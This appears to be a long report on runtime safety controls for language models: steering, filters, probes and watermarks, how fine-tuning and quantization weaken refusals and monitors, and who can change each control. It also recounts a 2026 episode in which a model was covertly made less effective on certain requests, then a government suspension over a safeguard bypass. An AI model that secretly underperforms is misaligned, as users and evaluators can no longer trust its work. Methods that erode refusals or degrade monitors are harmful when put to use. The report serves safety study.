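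Access is a bigger obstacle, because a bank that rents its model can use either form of steering only if the host allows it. To make the effect permanent, the bank can build some steering vectors into the weights, but they are then no longer runtime controls.

For most rules, the bank should start with a prompt, which is easier to write and usually works better than steering. Steering seems most useful for a broad tendency that a prompt fails to correct, such as the flattery Harari found in a GPT-4o assistant despite instructions against it. Even then, the best evidence favors combining steering with a prompt.

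Steering also gives the model no instruction that it could repeat to a user. Someone who obtained the vector would have to run tests to learn its effect, because it is just a list of numbers. Outputs alone may not reveal whether a behavior comes from steering or from training. The bank should therefore record the full prompt, vector, layer and strength used for each answer, or it won't be able to explain that answer later.

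### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, users could see when a request about cybersecurity or biology fell back to another model. But according to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic would not tell users when it made Fable 5 less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. It would do this by changing the prompt, using steering vectors or applying parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

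Parameter-efficient fine-tuning usually produces an adapter, which software can switch on for some requests and off for others, so training can also produce a runtime control. Anthropic listed the three methods as examples and did not say which it used.

Anthropic intended to reduce the model's ability, an effect that Cai and colleagues had measured as a side effect, but it still had to confine the loss to the targeted work. In the revised system card, Anthropic disclosed that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of Mythos 5, along with what it called apparent distress. It found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched.

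Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The share of those organizations' own traffic affected could be large. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organizations, and each sent an average amount, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to about 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, the figure would be about 3%.

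The company's stated reason was that Fable 5 could speed up other developers' work on dangerous systems that might lack comparable safeguards. The company's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but those terms do little to stop people willing to break them.

### The case for hiding it

Anthropic later explained why it had hidden the safeguard, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that this takes time to build. A hidden one can target a narrower set of requests, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives.

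The argument is sound within limits. An attacker can learn from a notice whether an attempt triggered the classifier. To keep people from finding the classifier's boundary, the developer has to block a wide range of requests similar to those it most wants to stop, as Anthropic did with its safety margin for cybersecurity. Without the notice, an attacker can judge only by the quality of the answer, and a slightly worse answer is hard to recognize.

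*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) questions this reasoning. If hidden safeguards are harder to defeat, why did Anthropic not use them for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which seem more dangerous? One possible answer is that hidden safeguards would also have harmed legitimate users in those fields. A security team that received a deliberately weak analysis might conclude that its software was safe and leave a serious flaw in place.

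### Trust and the problem of corrupted results

Critics objected to both the restriction and its secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who develops open-weight models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was addressing its concern about proliferation by misleading its users. He considered the visible filters frustrating but legitimate, and asked why the company had not used one for AI research too. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported similar criticism from Dean Ball, a former White House technology policy adviser, who called the policy "secret sabotage".

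The practical objection is that nobody outside Anthropic could tell which answers the safeguard had affected. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes safety researchers who hesitated to use the model because their work was close to frontier development. It also points out that users can't report false positives they don't know about. Anthropic would therefore have had less information to correct the classifier, and outsiders would have been unlikely to notice if its scope grew.

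The same uncertainty could make evaluations unreliable. If a laboratory tests how well Fable 5 can design a training system and gets a poor result, the model may lack the ability, or the safeguard may have reduced it. An average of 0.03% across all traffic is no guide here, because every question in such a test falls in or near the targeted area. Experiments that researchers built with the model's help could also contain deliberately weakened work.

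In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's reason for wanting a narrow safeguard but thought the company had misjudged the harm. He argued that having a few percent of users worry that the model may be working against them does more damage than a visible fallback that triggers ten times as often. In partial defense, he noted that every AI company already suppresses some kinds of answers in ways users can't see, including through training.

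Secret runtime controls are easier to abuse than secret changes to a model's weights. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that a company could apply a hidden intervention to one political group or even one person, and introduce or withdraw it quickly. A change to the shared weights would reach everyone who uses them, so outsiders would be more likely to notice it.

Forethought also points to a conflict with Claude's constitution, under which Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Anthropic trained the model toward that standard and then added a control that plausibly made the product break it, so even a perfect record of the model's training would not have revealed the problem.

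### The reversal

Anthropic backed down within about two days. It told reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Flagged requests about frontier development would now get the same visible treatment as those about cybersecurity and biology. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, as its argument for secrecy implies.

A reader who commented on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* soon encountered a new safeguard, which sent the reader's request to Opus 4.8 during a check of possibly incorrect mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The work was high quality, and the reader said that only the notice had revealed the switch.

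Anthropic revised the system card on June 11. According to the list of changes at the front, Anthropic had altered both the safeguards and their description, but a later section on the model's welfare still discusses the original version. The new description omits the three methods and the 0.03% estimate, so readers who want those details need an old copy or a quotation from one.

Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI development entirely. Lambert credited the company with changing quickly but thought it had not fully restored trust.

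Forethought proposes that AI companies promise not to use undisclosed interventions that alter answers under certain conditions, and prominently announce any they do use. It also suggests a "system spec" covering the whole deployed system. Either would give employees a clear standard against which to report violations. Users would still have to trust the company to comply, and Forethought describes the protection as rather weak until third parties can verify compliance.

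## What survives fine-tuning, quantization and copying

A bank that downloads an open-weight model rarely runs it exactly as released. Its engineers may fine-tune the model on past customer chats, and whoever hosts it may quantize it to save memory. Either step can weaken behavior the developer trained into the model. The bank's own prompts and filters stay the same, but they are now used with a modified model.

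### Refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could weaken a chat model's safety training even when the new data contained nothing harmful. Later work has confirmed this many times, with effects ranging from negligible to severe.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two released models on ordinary instructions and answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 6.2% of the harmful requests in a standard test before fine-tuning and 75.4% after training on 100 harmless examples. Extra safety training beforehand did not reliably help. Training on 256 additional safety examples lowered the model's compliance rate to zero, but the same harmless fine-tuning then raised it to 85.7%. A perfect score before fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model will score well afterwards.

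The type of fine-tuning makes a large difference. Guo and colleagues got these results by updating all the weights. When they trained a small adapter instead, the model became slightly safer than before with 100 examples, but not with 5,000.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, also used adapters. They gave Llama-2-7B their own safety training and then trained it on an ordinary task. The model complied with 66% of harmful requests after training on 5,000 mathematics problems, but with 6.2% after training to label 5,000 film reviews as positive or negative.

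The mildest result comes from Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, who fine-tuned Meta's own chat version of that model on harmless instructions.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | What the training changed | Harmful requests answered, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 harmless examples | All weights | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 harmless examples | Adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% |
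| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,000 harmless examples | Adapter | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5,000 harmless examples | Adapter | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmless instructions | Adapter | 0% | 3.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | The same kind of data, 5% of it harmful | Adapter | 0% | 40.4% |

The three groups used different test questions and different automatic judges, so comparisons within one group's results are safer than comparisons between groups.

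The 75.4% figure probably overstates what a careful company would experience. The same training run cut Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 69% to 55%, and the bank would presumably notice such a large drop. The adapter runs are more worrying because a bank that tested only its assistant's usefulness would have found little wrong. After 5,000 examples, Llama still scored 65% on MMLU, but it answered almost half of the harmful requests.

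### Why refusals fail before other abilities

Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. They read off the model's leaning at each layer with

m = (highest logit among refusal tokens) − (highest logit among compliance tokens)

A positive m means the model is about to refuse. In the fine-tuned Llama, the refusal logits still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logits rose earlier and higher, so m never became positive.

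They also copied the last layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the first token of the answer, which restored 96.9% of the lost margin. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only the conversion to logits comes after the last layer, so copying its activations comes close to copying the first word of the answer. The ease with which refusals return is better evidence. When the researchers made each answer start with a fixed apology, compliance in the version with 10,000 extra safety examples fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. The apology contains no information about harm, so the model must have kept most of what it needed to refuse.

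Tan and colleagues found damage earlier in the network. For each layer they compared the activations for harmful and harmless requests and computed

separation = (distance between the two groups' averages) / (average spread within the groups)

Fine-tuning reduced this separation in most layers, and reduced it more when the data included harmful examples. The two accounts can both be true if harmless data mainly disturbs the last step while harmful data also blurs the distinction, but nobody seems to have tested that directly.

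Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the weights during training. They first trained a separate copy of the model on harmful answers and took the difference between its weights and the original ones as a "danger direction" V. They then fine-tuned the original on harmless data and measured how far it had moved that way after t steps:

p(t) = (θ_t − θ_0) · V / ‖V‖

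Here θ_0 is the list of starting weights, θ_t is the list after t steps, and ‖V‖ is the length of V. In Qwen3-8B, p rose from 0 to about 6 while a safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.

If this pattern is common, safety tests can be falsely reassuring. The bank's model might still pass after a first round of fine-tuning that uses up most of its safety margin, and a smaller second round might then cause a collapse. Wang and colleagues use the same directions to give each training example a risk score, which would let the bank screen data that an ordinary toxicity filter lets through.

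### Repairing and preventing the damage

The simplest precaution is to keep the original weights. Ostermann and colleagues rate full fine-tuning as hard to reverse and adapters as easy to reverse, because an engineer can detach them. But detaching an adapter also discards whatever the bank wanted the model to learn.

Restoring refusals while keeping the new skill takes few safety examples. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring compliance with harmful requests back to zero. Fifty were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. General abilities mostly held up, although in one case accuracy on a reading test fell by almost 11 percentage points.

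Alssum and colleagues tried to prevent the loss in the first place. They treat it as forgetting, which neural networks commonly do when they learn one task after another. Their best method, dark experience replay, mixes a few old safety examples into the new training and minimizes

(error on the new task) + λ · ‖f(x) − z‖²

where x is a stored harmful request, z is the list of logits the safe model gave for it, f(x) is the list the model gives now, and λ sets the strength of the reminder. With 250 safety examples among 5,000 mathematics problems, compliance was 0.5% instead of 66%. The share of mathematics problems solved fell from 24.8% to 22%.

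The method also worked when a tenth of the new data was harmful. The model complied with 2.3% of harmful requests, compared with 76.7% without protection. However, its refusal rate on harmless requests that look dangerous rose from 1.3% to 14.4%. The bank's customers would see fewer refusals, because most of them don't write requests designed to look dangerous, but a question about reporting fraud might well be refused.

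An alternative called learning without forgetting keeps the model's last-layer activations on the new data close to those of the safe model, without storing any safety examples. A model trained this way refused 3% of harmless requests and complied with 2.7% of harmful ones. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, it complied with 55.6% of harmful requests. The method is therefore better suited to a bank that controls its own training data than to a service that accepts data from anyone.

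### What rounding does to a trained change

Quantization stores each weight as the nearest value on a coarse grid. Suppose the grid has steps of 0.1, and safety training moved one weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5, so the trained change disappears. If training had instead moved the weight from 0.54 to 0.56, the rounded value would have gone from 0.5 to 0.6, turning a change of 0.02 into one of 0.1.

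Quantization erases some of the weight changes made in training and enlarges others, and over many weights these two effects partly cancel. If weights fall at random positions between grid points, a change of size δ crosses a rounding boundary with probability δ/Δ, where Δ is the grid spacing. With δ = 0.02 and Δ = 0.1, 80% of the trained changes vanish and 20% become five times too large, so the average change is still 0.02. Quantization therefore adds a lot of noise to the training but doesn't simply undo it.

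Finer grids add less rounding error. Four bits allow 16 values and eight bits allow 256, so over the same range the steps at eight bits are 17 times smaller, about 0.006 in this example. The weights 0.52 and 0.54 would then stay distinct. Real methods do better than plain rounding. AWQ, for example, uses the activations on sample texts to identify the weights that matter most and protects them.

### Safety measured after quantization

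Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, compared four quantization methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The original model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests.

| Method | Does it also fine-tune the model? | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | No | 10.5% | 17.4% | 29.5% | 38.6% |
| AQLM | Yes | 17.1% | 18.5% | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| LLM-QAT | Yes | 15.1% | 16.9% | 25.4% | 36.9% |
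| QLoRA | Yes, with an adapter | 41.7% | 42.3% | 67.3% | 82.0% |
| Q-resafe, the repair | Yes | 1.6% | 1.8% | 5.9% | 12.4% |

Three of the four methods compared fine-tune the model on a small dataset while compressing it, so their results combine damage from fine-tuning with damage from compression. The choice of data matters a great deal. When Chen and colleagues put ten harmful examples in that dataset, the 4-bit QLoRA model complied with 85.3% of harmful requests. A bank that gets a quantized model from an unfamiliar supplier should ask what data was used during compression.

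AWQ best isolates the effect of rounding, but its results depend on how the software samples tokens. In a separate test with six sampling settings, the unquantized Llama complied with 18% to 30% of harmful requests, and 4-bit AWQ added 4 to 17 percentage points. For Gemma-7B, it added 6 to 8 points to a starting rate of about 10%. On Llama, the choice of sampling settings, which any host can change, mattered about as much as the quantization.

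Rounding error should be far smaller at 8 bits than at 4, so the small gap between the 8-bit and 4-bit results is hard to explain by rounding error alone. Some of the loss may come from other parts of the procedure or from noise in the test.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, found a moderate loss of safety in the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits roughly doubled the model's compliance with harmful requests, from 10.7% to 21.0%, while its average accuracy on general tasks fell only from 68% to 65%. When the activations were also reduced to 4 bits, compliance rose to 25.7% and accuracy fell to 56%.

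Liu and colleagues suspect that safety training leaves a model close to an edge, where any small disturbance can push it over. They express this as

robustness gap = E[ f(θ + ρv) ] − f(θ)

where f is the model's error on safety examples, v is random noise and ρ is its size. A large gap means that the weights work well only if nobody disturbs them. Adding random noise to the weights did raise compliance, to between 15% and 17%, which fits this explanation.

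The remedy starts with 100 steps of extra safety training. A short second stage then tries random disturbances and moves the weights toward values that tolerate them. Most of the improvement came from the safety training. With 4-bit weights, it reduced compliance from 21.0% to 9.0%, and the second stage left that figure unchanged. When the activations were also 4-bit, the second stage reduced compliance slightly, from 14.7% to 12.3%.

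Other groups have tried to build the repair into quantization. Q-resafe estimates which weights matter most for safety and retrains those, using the unquantized model's answers as the good examples. Although it updates 60% of the weights in its standard setting, it takes only about an hour on a graphics processor.

Tan and colleagues choose the quantization settings so that the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests separate again. They applied this to a Llama-2 model that had complied with 44.2% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on partly harmful data. The rate fell to 8.7% with 8-bit weights and activations, and to 13.6% with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. With 4-bit weights and activations it fell to 2.9%, but only because the model was barely working. Its accuracy on MMLU dropped to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.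 Because these settings were chosen to restore safety, the results give a host that quantizes in the ordinary way no reason to expect a safer model.

A customer of a rented model may not know that the host has quantized it. The published evidence mostly covers models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and larger models may lose less safety when quantized. Until someone measures that, safety results for the original weights are only a rough guide to a quantized copy.

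### Prompts and filters around changed weights

The bank's system prompt stays in place, but it works only through the model's weights, which have changed. Tan and colleagues tested leaving out a safety prompt during fine-tuning and restoring it when the model is in use. When 5% of the training data was harmful, compliance was 11.5% with this method and 40.4% without it. The prompt helped, but not enough to make up for the damage. The fixed apology in Guo and colleagues' experiment also had uneven effects, and the version with only 256 extra safety examples still complied with 34.9% of harmful requests.

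A separate text filter is more robust because it works on the model's text, not its activations. But more harmful answers can get through even if the filter still catches the same share of them. Suppose an output filter catches 95% of harmful answers. If the model complies with 6.2% of harmful requests, about 0.3% of those requests produce a harmful answer that gets past the filter. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 75.4%, that share rises to almost 4%. The filter's threshold may also need adjusting, because the fine-tuned model may write in a style that was absent from the filter's training data.

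Probes read the activations directly, so changes to the weights can affect them more. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained simple probes on two models, froze the probes and ran them on up to twelve altered versions of each model. Duan scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example, such as a harmful request, above a random negative one. Duan counted an AUC drop of 0.05 or more as large.

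| Change to the model | Probes with a large drop | Probes no longer usable |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning an adapter on a 4-bit model | 54% | 14% |

Probes for private information degraded most, with large drops in 57% of cases, and probes for refusal degraded least, with large drops in 8%. For probes that detect harmful requests, the median loss of AUC was only 0.024, but at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests, their median detection rate fell by 10 percentage points.

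Duan repaired these probes in all 111 damaged cases that needed it by using unlabeled texts to realign the new activations with the old ones. This makes sense if fine-tuning moves the relevant information to a slightly different direction without erasing it.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast between quantization and fine-tuning. However, its standard probes clearly deteriorated after fine-tuning on refusals, whereas Duan's refusal probes had been stable on the same test questions. The bank should therefore recheck every probe after fine-tuning, even those that did well in another study. The paper's alternative probes, which describe each text by its distance from a set of reference texts, deteriorated much less.

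### Steering vectors carried to another version

Direct tests of steering vectors on altered models are scarce. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) ran the best one for fine-tuning in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They trained one vector for each layer to make a model better at mathematics, then moved the vectors between related versions of that model: the base model, the "instruct" version that follows instructions, and a version specialized in mathematics. The table shows how much of the benefit remained, as a percentage of the gain from vectors trained on the receiving model itself.

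| Model family | From base to instruct | From instruct to base | From mathematics to instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 36% | −34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 28% | – |

The negative figure means the vectors made the model worse than it was without them. Vectors transferred fairly well from the base model to its instruct version, but much less well the other way around.

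The bank's own fine-tuning would probably change the weights less than the training that separates a base model from an instruct version, so a vector might transfer better than in these experiments. But none of them steered a model away from a topic. A vector that loses half of its effect on a mathematics test only lowers the score, whereas the same loss at the bank would halve the effect of a compliance control without any error message.

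Quantization seems to disrupt steering much less. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) tested a more elaborate form of steering, which uses several directions, on Gemma and Granite models. Steering fitted at full precision removed 88% to 92% of toxic output from the quantized models, about the same as steering refitted after quantization. Quantization shifted the models' average activations by 7% to 11% at 4 bits and by 2% to 3% at 8 bits.

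Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, computed separate vectors for the original and quantized versions of four models. They compared the vectors' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was at least 0.989 at 8 bits and 0.945 at 4 bits. They did not test the original vectors on the quantized models, but the high similarity suggests that the original vectors would usually work.

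Quantization can degrade the model itself, so both the model and the vector need checking. In the same experiments, Mistral-7B, one of the four models tested, solved 54.5% of a set of school mathematics problems at full precision and 36.5% at 4 bits, without any steering.

### DeepSeek inside and outside its own app

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers its R1 model both in an app and as downloadable weights, so outsiders can see which restrictions remain when the weights are copied. In January 2025, Wired tried R1 in DeepSeek's app, on another company's servers and on one of its own computers. In the app, R1 began a detailed answer about how the Chinese authorities treat journalists. Before R1 had finished, the answer vanished and a short message appeared, suggesting a different topic.

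The model had already written most of that answer, so something outside its weights must have removed it. Nothing deleted answers this way outside the app, but the model still avoided some political subjects or repeated the Chinese government's position, which suggests that this behavior came from training.

A refusal in one place but not in another could have several causes. Another host may use a different system prompt or a quantized copy, and most people who run "R1" at home use one of the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. The deleted answers are the clearest case, because users saw them appear before they were deleted.

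Fine-tuning can weaken these restrictions just as it weakens safety training. The American company Perplexity fine-tuned R1 to answer political questions more openly and published the result. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a 70-billion-weight version in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. At full precision it answered freely, but a quantized copy again gave some refusals in line with the Chinese government's position. This is only one model, but the rounding example would also predict that coarser storage loses some of the small changes made by later training.

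### Moving a runtime control into the weights

A bank that wants a runtime control to travel with the model can sometimes build it in. With a constant steering vector, this takes only arithmetic. Part of a layer computes

y = Wx + b

where x is the input, W is a table of weights and b is a fixed list of numbers called the bias. Steering adds αv to the result, and

(Wx + b) + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

An engineer can therefore store b + αv as the new bias and switch the steering software off. The output is the same for every input, apart from tiny rounding differences. Many models have no bias at that point, so the engineer would have to add one, and the host's software would have to support it. A fixed bonus on certain tokens can be stored in the same way, as a bias on the final logits.

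The equivalence holds only if the software adds the same vector at every token and for every user. Heyman and Vandeputte's method can't be stored as a bias because it varies the strength with the activations. If the vector is stored as a bias, the bank also can't steer customers' chats without steering its advisers' chats.

A system prompt has no such shortcut, because its effect depends on the whole conversation. The usual solution is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Here the teacher is the model with the prompt s and the student is the same model without it. Training minimizes

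E[ Σ_t KL( π_0(· | s, x, y_<t) ‖ π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ) ]

where x is a customer's message, y_<t is the answer up to token t, π_0 gives the teacher's probabilities and π_θ gives the student's. KL is the same measure of difference that reinforcement learning uses to keep a model close to its starting point.

The student also learns the prompt's failures. In the earlier example with logits, the answer about gold had only a 27% chance of starting with a refusal under the bank's prompt, and a perfect student would copy that 27%. To make the student follow the rule more reliably, the bank would have to remove the bad answers before training, much as Kutasov and colleagues kept only the transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation.

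Steering can also enter the weights unintentionally, through training data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes student models trained on number sequences generated by a steered model. Within 1,000 training steps, the students' activations had shifted in a direction similar to the steering vector, and the students picked up the associated traits. The effect was weaker when training updated all the weights than when it used an adapter. A company that trains a new model on its current assistant's answers could copy that assistant's steering, even if the answers look unremarkable.

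A steering vector can also sometimes be converted into prompt text. Sinii and colleagues found that their vector at the last layer of a mathematics model mostly made answers begin with the word "To". Adding that word to the end of each prompt, without steering, gave about three quarters of the vector's benefit.

### Text watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that lets a detector recognize a model's output. In a common design, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to pick half of the vocabulary at random, and adds a small bonus to the logits of that half. Readers notice nothing, but a detector with the key can count how many tokens come from the favored halves. For a text of T tokens with g favored ones, it computes

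z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

Ordinary text gives a z near 0. If 130 of 200 tokens are favored, z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2, which would happen by chance about once in 75,000 texts.

This watermark is a runtime control. It stays in place when the host fine-tunes or quantizes the model, because the software adds the bonus after the model computes its logits. But anyone who downloads the weights can generate text without the watermark, because it isn't part of them. A constant bias can't replace it, since the favored half of the vocabulary changes with every token.

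Training can put a watermark into the weights, so it remains when someone downloads the model. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2024), Gu, Li and colleagues trained student models on the behavior of a watermarked teacher, and the students produced detectable watermarks with ordinary sampling software. The watermark faded when the researchers fine-tuned the students further on normal text. A watermark added by the sampling software survives fine-tuning, but it is lost when someone downloads the weights and runs them with other software.

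This is awkward for the EU, whose AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. The first draft of its voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling such content, from December 2025, called for developers of open-weight models to encode marks in the weights during training, so that companies building on the models could comply more easily. A mark can accompany a downloaded model only if it is in the weights. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that such a mark would be detected much more reliably in text from unmodified copies than in text from fine-tuned ones.

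### Each control after each change

The table covers the case where the same host keeps running the assistant after fine-tuning or quantization, and a different organization runs the copy. A developer may publish a recommended prompt or filter with its weights, but the new host decides whether to use it.

| Control | After fine-tuning | After quantization | In a copy run elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
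| Trained-in refusals | Often weaker, sometimes drastically | Usually somewhat weaker, and much weaker at 2 or 3 bits | Present |
| System prompt | In place, but the model may follow it less well | In place, but needs retesting | Absent |
| Separate text filter | In place, may need a new threshold | In place | Absent |
| Probe | Often needs realigning | Usually still accurate | Absent |
| Steering vector | Keeps part of its effect and can do harm | Little loss in the few tests so far | Absent |
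| Steering vector stored as a bias | Present, but may fit the new activations less well | Probably little loss | Present |
| Prompt trained into the weights | Can fade like other training | Can lose part of its effect | Present |
| Watermark added during sampling | In place | In place | Absent |
| Watermark trained into the weights | Can fade | Little evidence | Present |

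## Who can change each control

Whoever runs the servers has the final say over every runtime control on them. If the bank rents its model, it can write its own system prompt and add its own filter, but the host can add text before that prompt, tighten a separate filter or stop the service. If the bank runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines, it has those powers.

The table lists the developer and the host as separate companies. When one company fills both roles, as Anthropic and OpenAI often do, it has the powers in both columns.

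| Control | Developer | Host | Deployer renting the model | User | Anyone running downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-in behavior | Adds or alters it by training; can test for it but not read it off the weights | Can alter it by fine-tuning or quantizing, if the contract allows | Can alter it only if the host offers fine-tuning | Sees only its effects | Can alter it and often remove it |
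| System prompt | Trains the model to give it more or less authority | Can add, alter, remove and read all of it | Controls its own text; may not see the host's | Usually can't see or change it | Writes and sees all of it |
| Filter | Can train one, and recommend or require it | Can add, alter, remove and inspect it | Can add its own; changes the host's only through settings on offer | Sees a notice at most | Can alter it or leave it out |
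| Steering and token scores | Can supply vectors or settings | Can add, alter, remove and inspect them | Only through settings on offer | Usually can't detect them | Can add, alter, remove and inspect them |

In practice "the host" can mean a single employee, as with the unapproved edit to Grok's prompt.

A developer can keep control of filters on another company's servers by making them a condition of supplying the model. Anthropic sells Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets the rules for its most capable models. It applies the same policies on every platform and keeps the real-time filters on for all traffic. Anthropic can insist on this because it could stop supplying a cloud company that refused. The developer of an open-weight model loses the power to insist once people have downloaded the file.

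A deployer that rents a model may have to wait for someone else to fix a problem. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic resolved the problem with the government and outside partners once it learned of it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). With downloaded weights, the agency could have changed the model or its filters without asking anyone, but it would also have had to find and fix every other fault itself.

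### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government on June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing either model.

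Although the directive didn't bar Americans, Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown that night. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government gave no details of its concern in its letter. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, and later identified the source as the report in which Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. In its statement that day, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. Anthropic accepted that a government should be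 able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent and grounded in technical facts.

Outsiders relied mostly on Anthropic's account, and the company was defending its own product. Its complaint about the process is easier to accept than its assessment of the danger, because a company can't fix a safeguard quickly if the order to withdraw the product doesn't identify the failure.

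Over the next two and a half weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained the new filter. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Department of Commerce, evaluated both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the tests give little support to the original decision.

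Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On June 26 the government approved its return to some US organizations. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Anthropic already knew who these customers were, so the government could decide on them by name. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on July 1.

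The episode also made identity checks a practical concern for other companies. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. A host with such controls could obey a similar order without cutting off users the order doesn't cover.

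### What a government can get in three weeks

A shutdown is the fastest change a government can get from a host, and it took Anthropic hours. A new filter took less than three weeks, including the government's tests, and Anthropic could install it without changing the model's weights.

The programmers' speed led to more false positives, because making a filter more precise takes longer than making it broader. For example, Anthropic didn't narrow Fable 5's biology filter until August. A government that wants a filter changed quickly can therefore expect it to block more, but not to be much better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

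Retraining Fable 5 to refuse the same requests would probably have taken longer, because Anthropic would have had to check that the new weights still behaved properly on other requests. Mythos 5 used the same weights, so retraining would also have hindered the security teams it was meant for, unless Anthropic split the two products into separate models and tested each one.

Removing the ability to find vulnerabilities would have been even harder. Finding security flaws takes much the same skill as finding ordinary bugs, so a model that couldn't do it would probably be a worse programmer. Three weeks would hardly have been enough to remove the ability to find security flaws, preserve the ability to find ordinary bugs, and show that both had been done.

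None of these measures would have worked on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The government could have ordered the developer to stop distributing it, but existing copies would have kept running without any new filter.

After the suspension, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to both its models and their safeguards, so that officials could test them before a broad release. It also promised to report significant bypasses quickly and to share the repaired safeguards for independent testing. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass, with four criteria:

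- how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. An agreed scale would give officials a basis for demanding a repair by a certain date and reserving shutdowns for the worst cases. But these commitments are voluntary, and the company whose filter failed would benefit from a low score.

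### Access by verified identity

An attacker and a defender can send identical requests, so the host can treat them differently only if it knows something about who is asking.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) relaxes the cybersecurity filters for customers who prove their identity and describe their work. Each of the program's three tiers includes Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 and some less capable models.

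| Tier | Intended work | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
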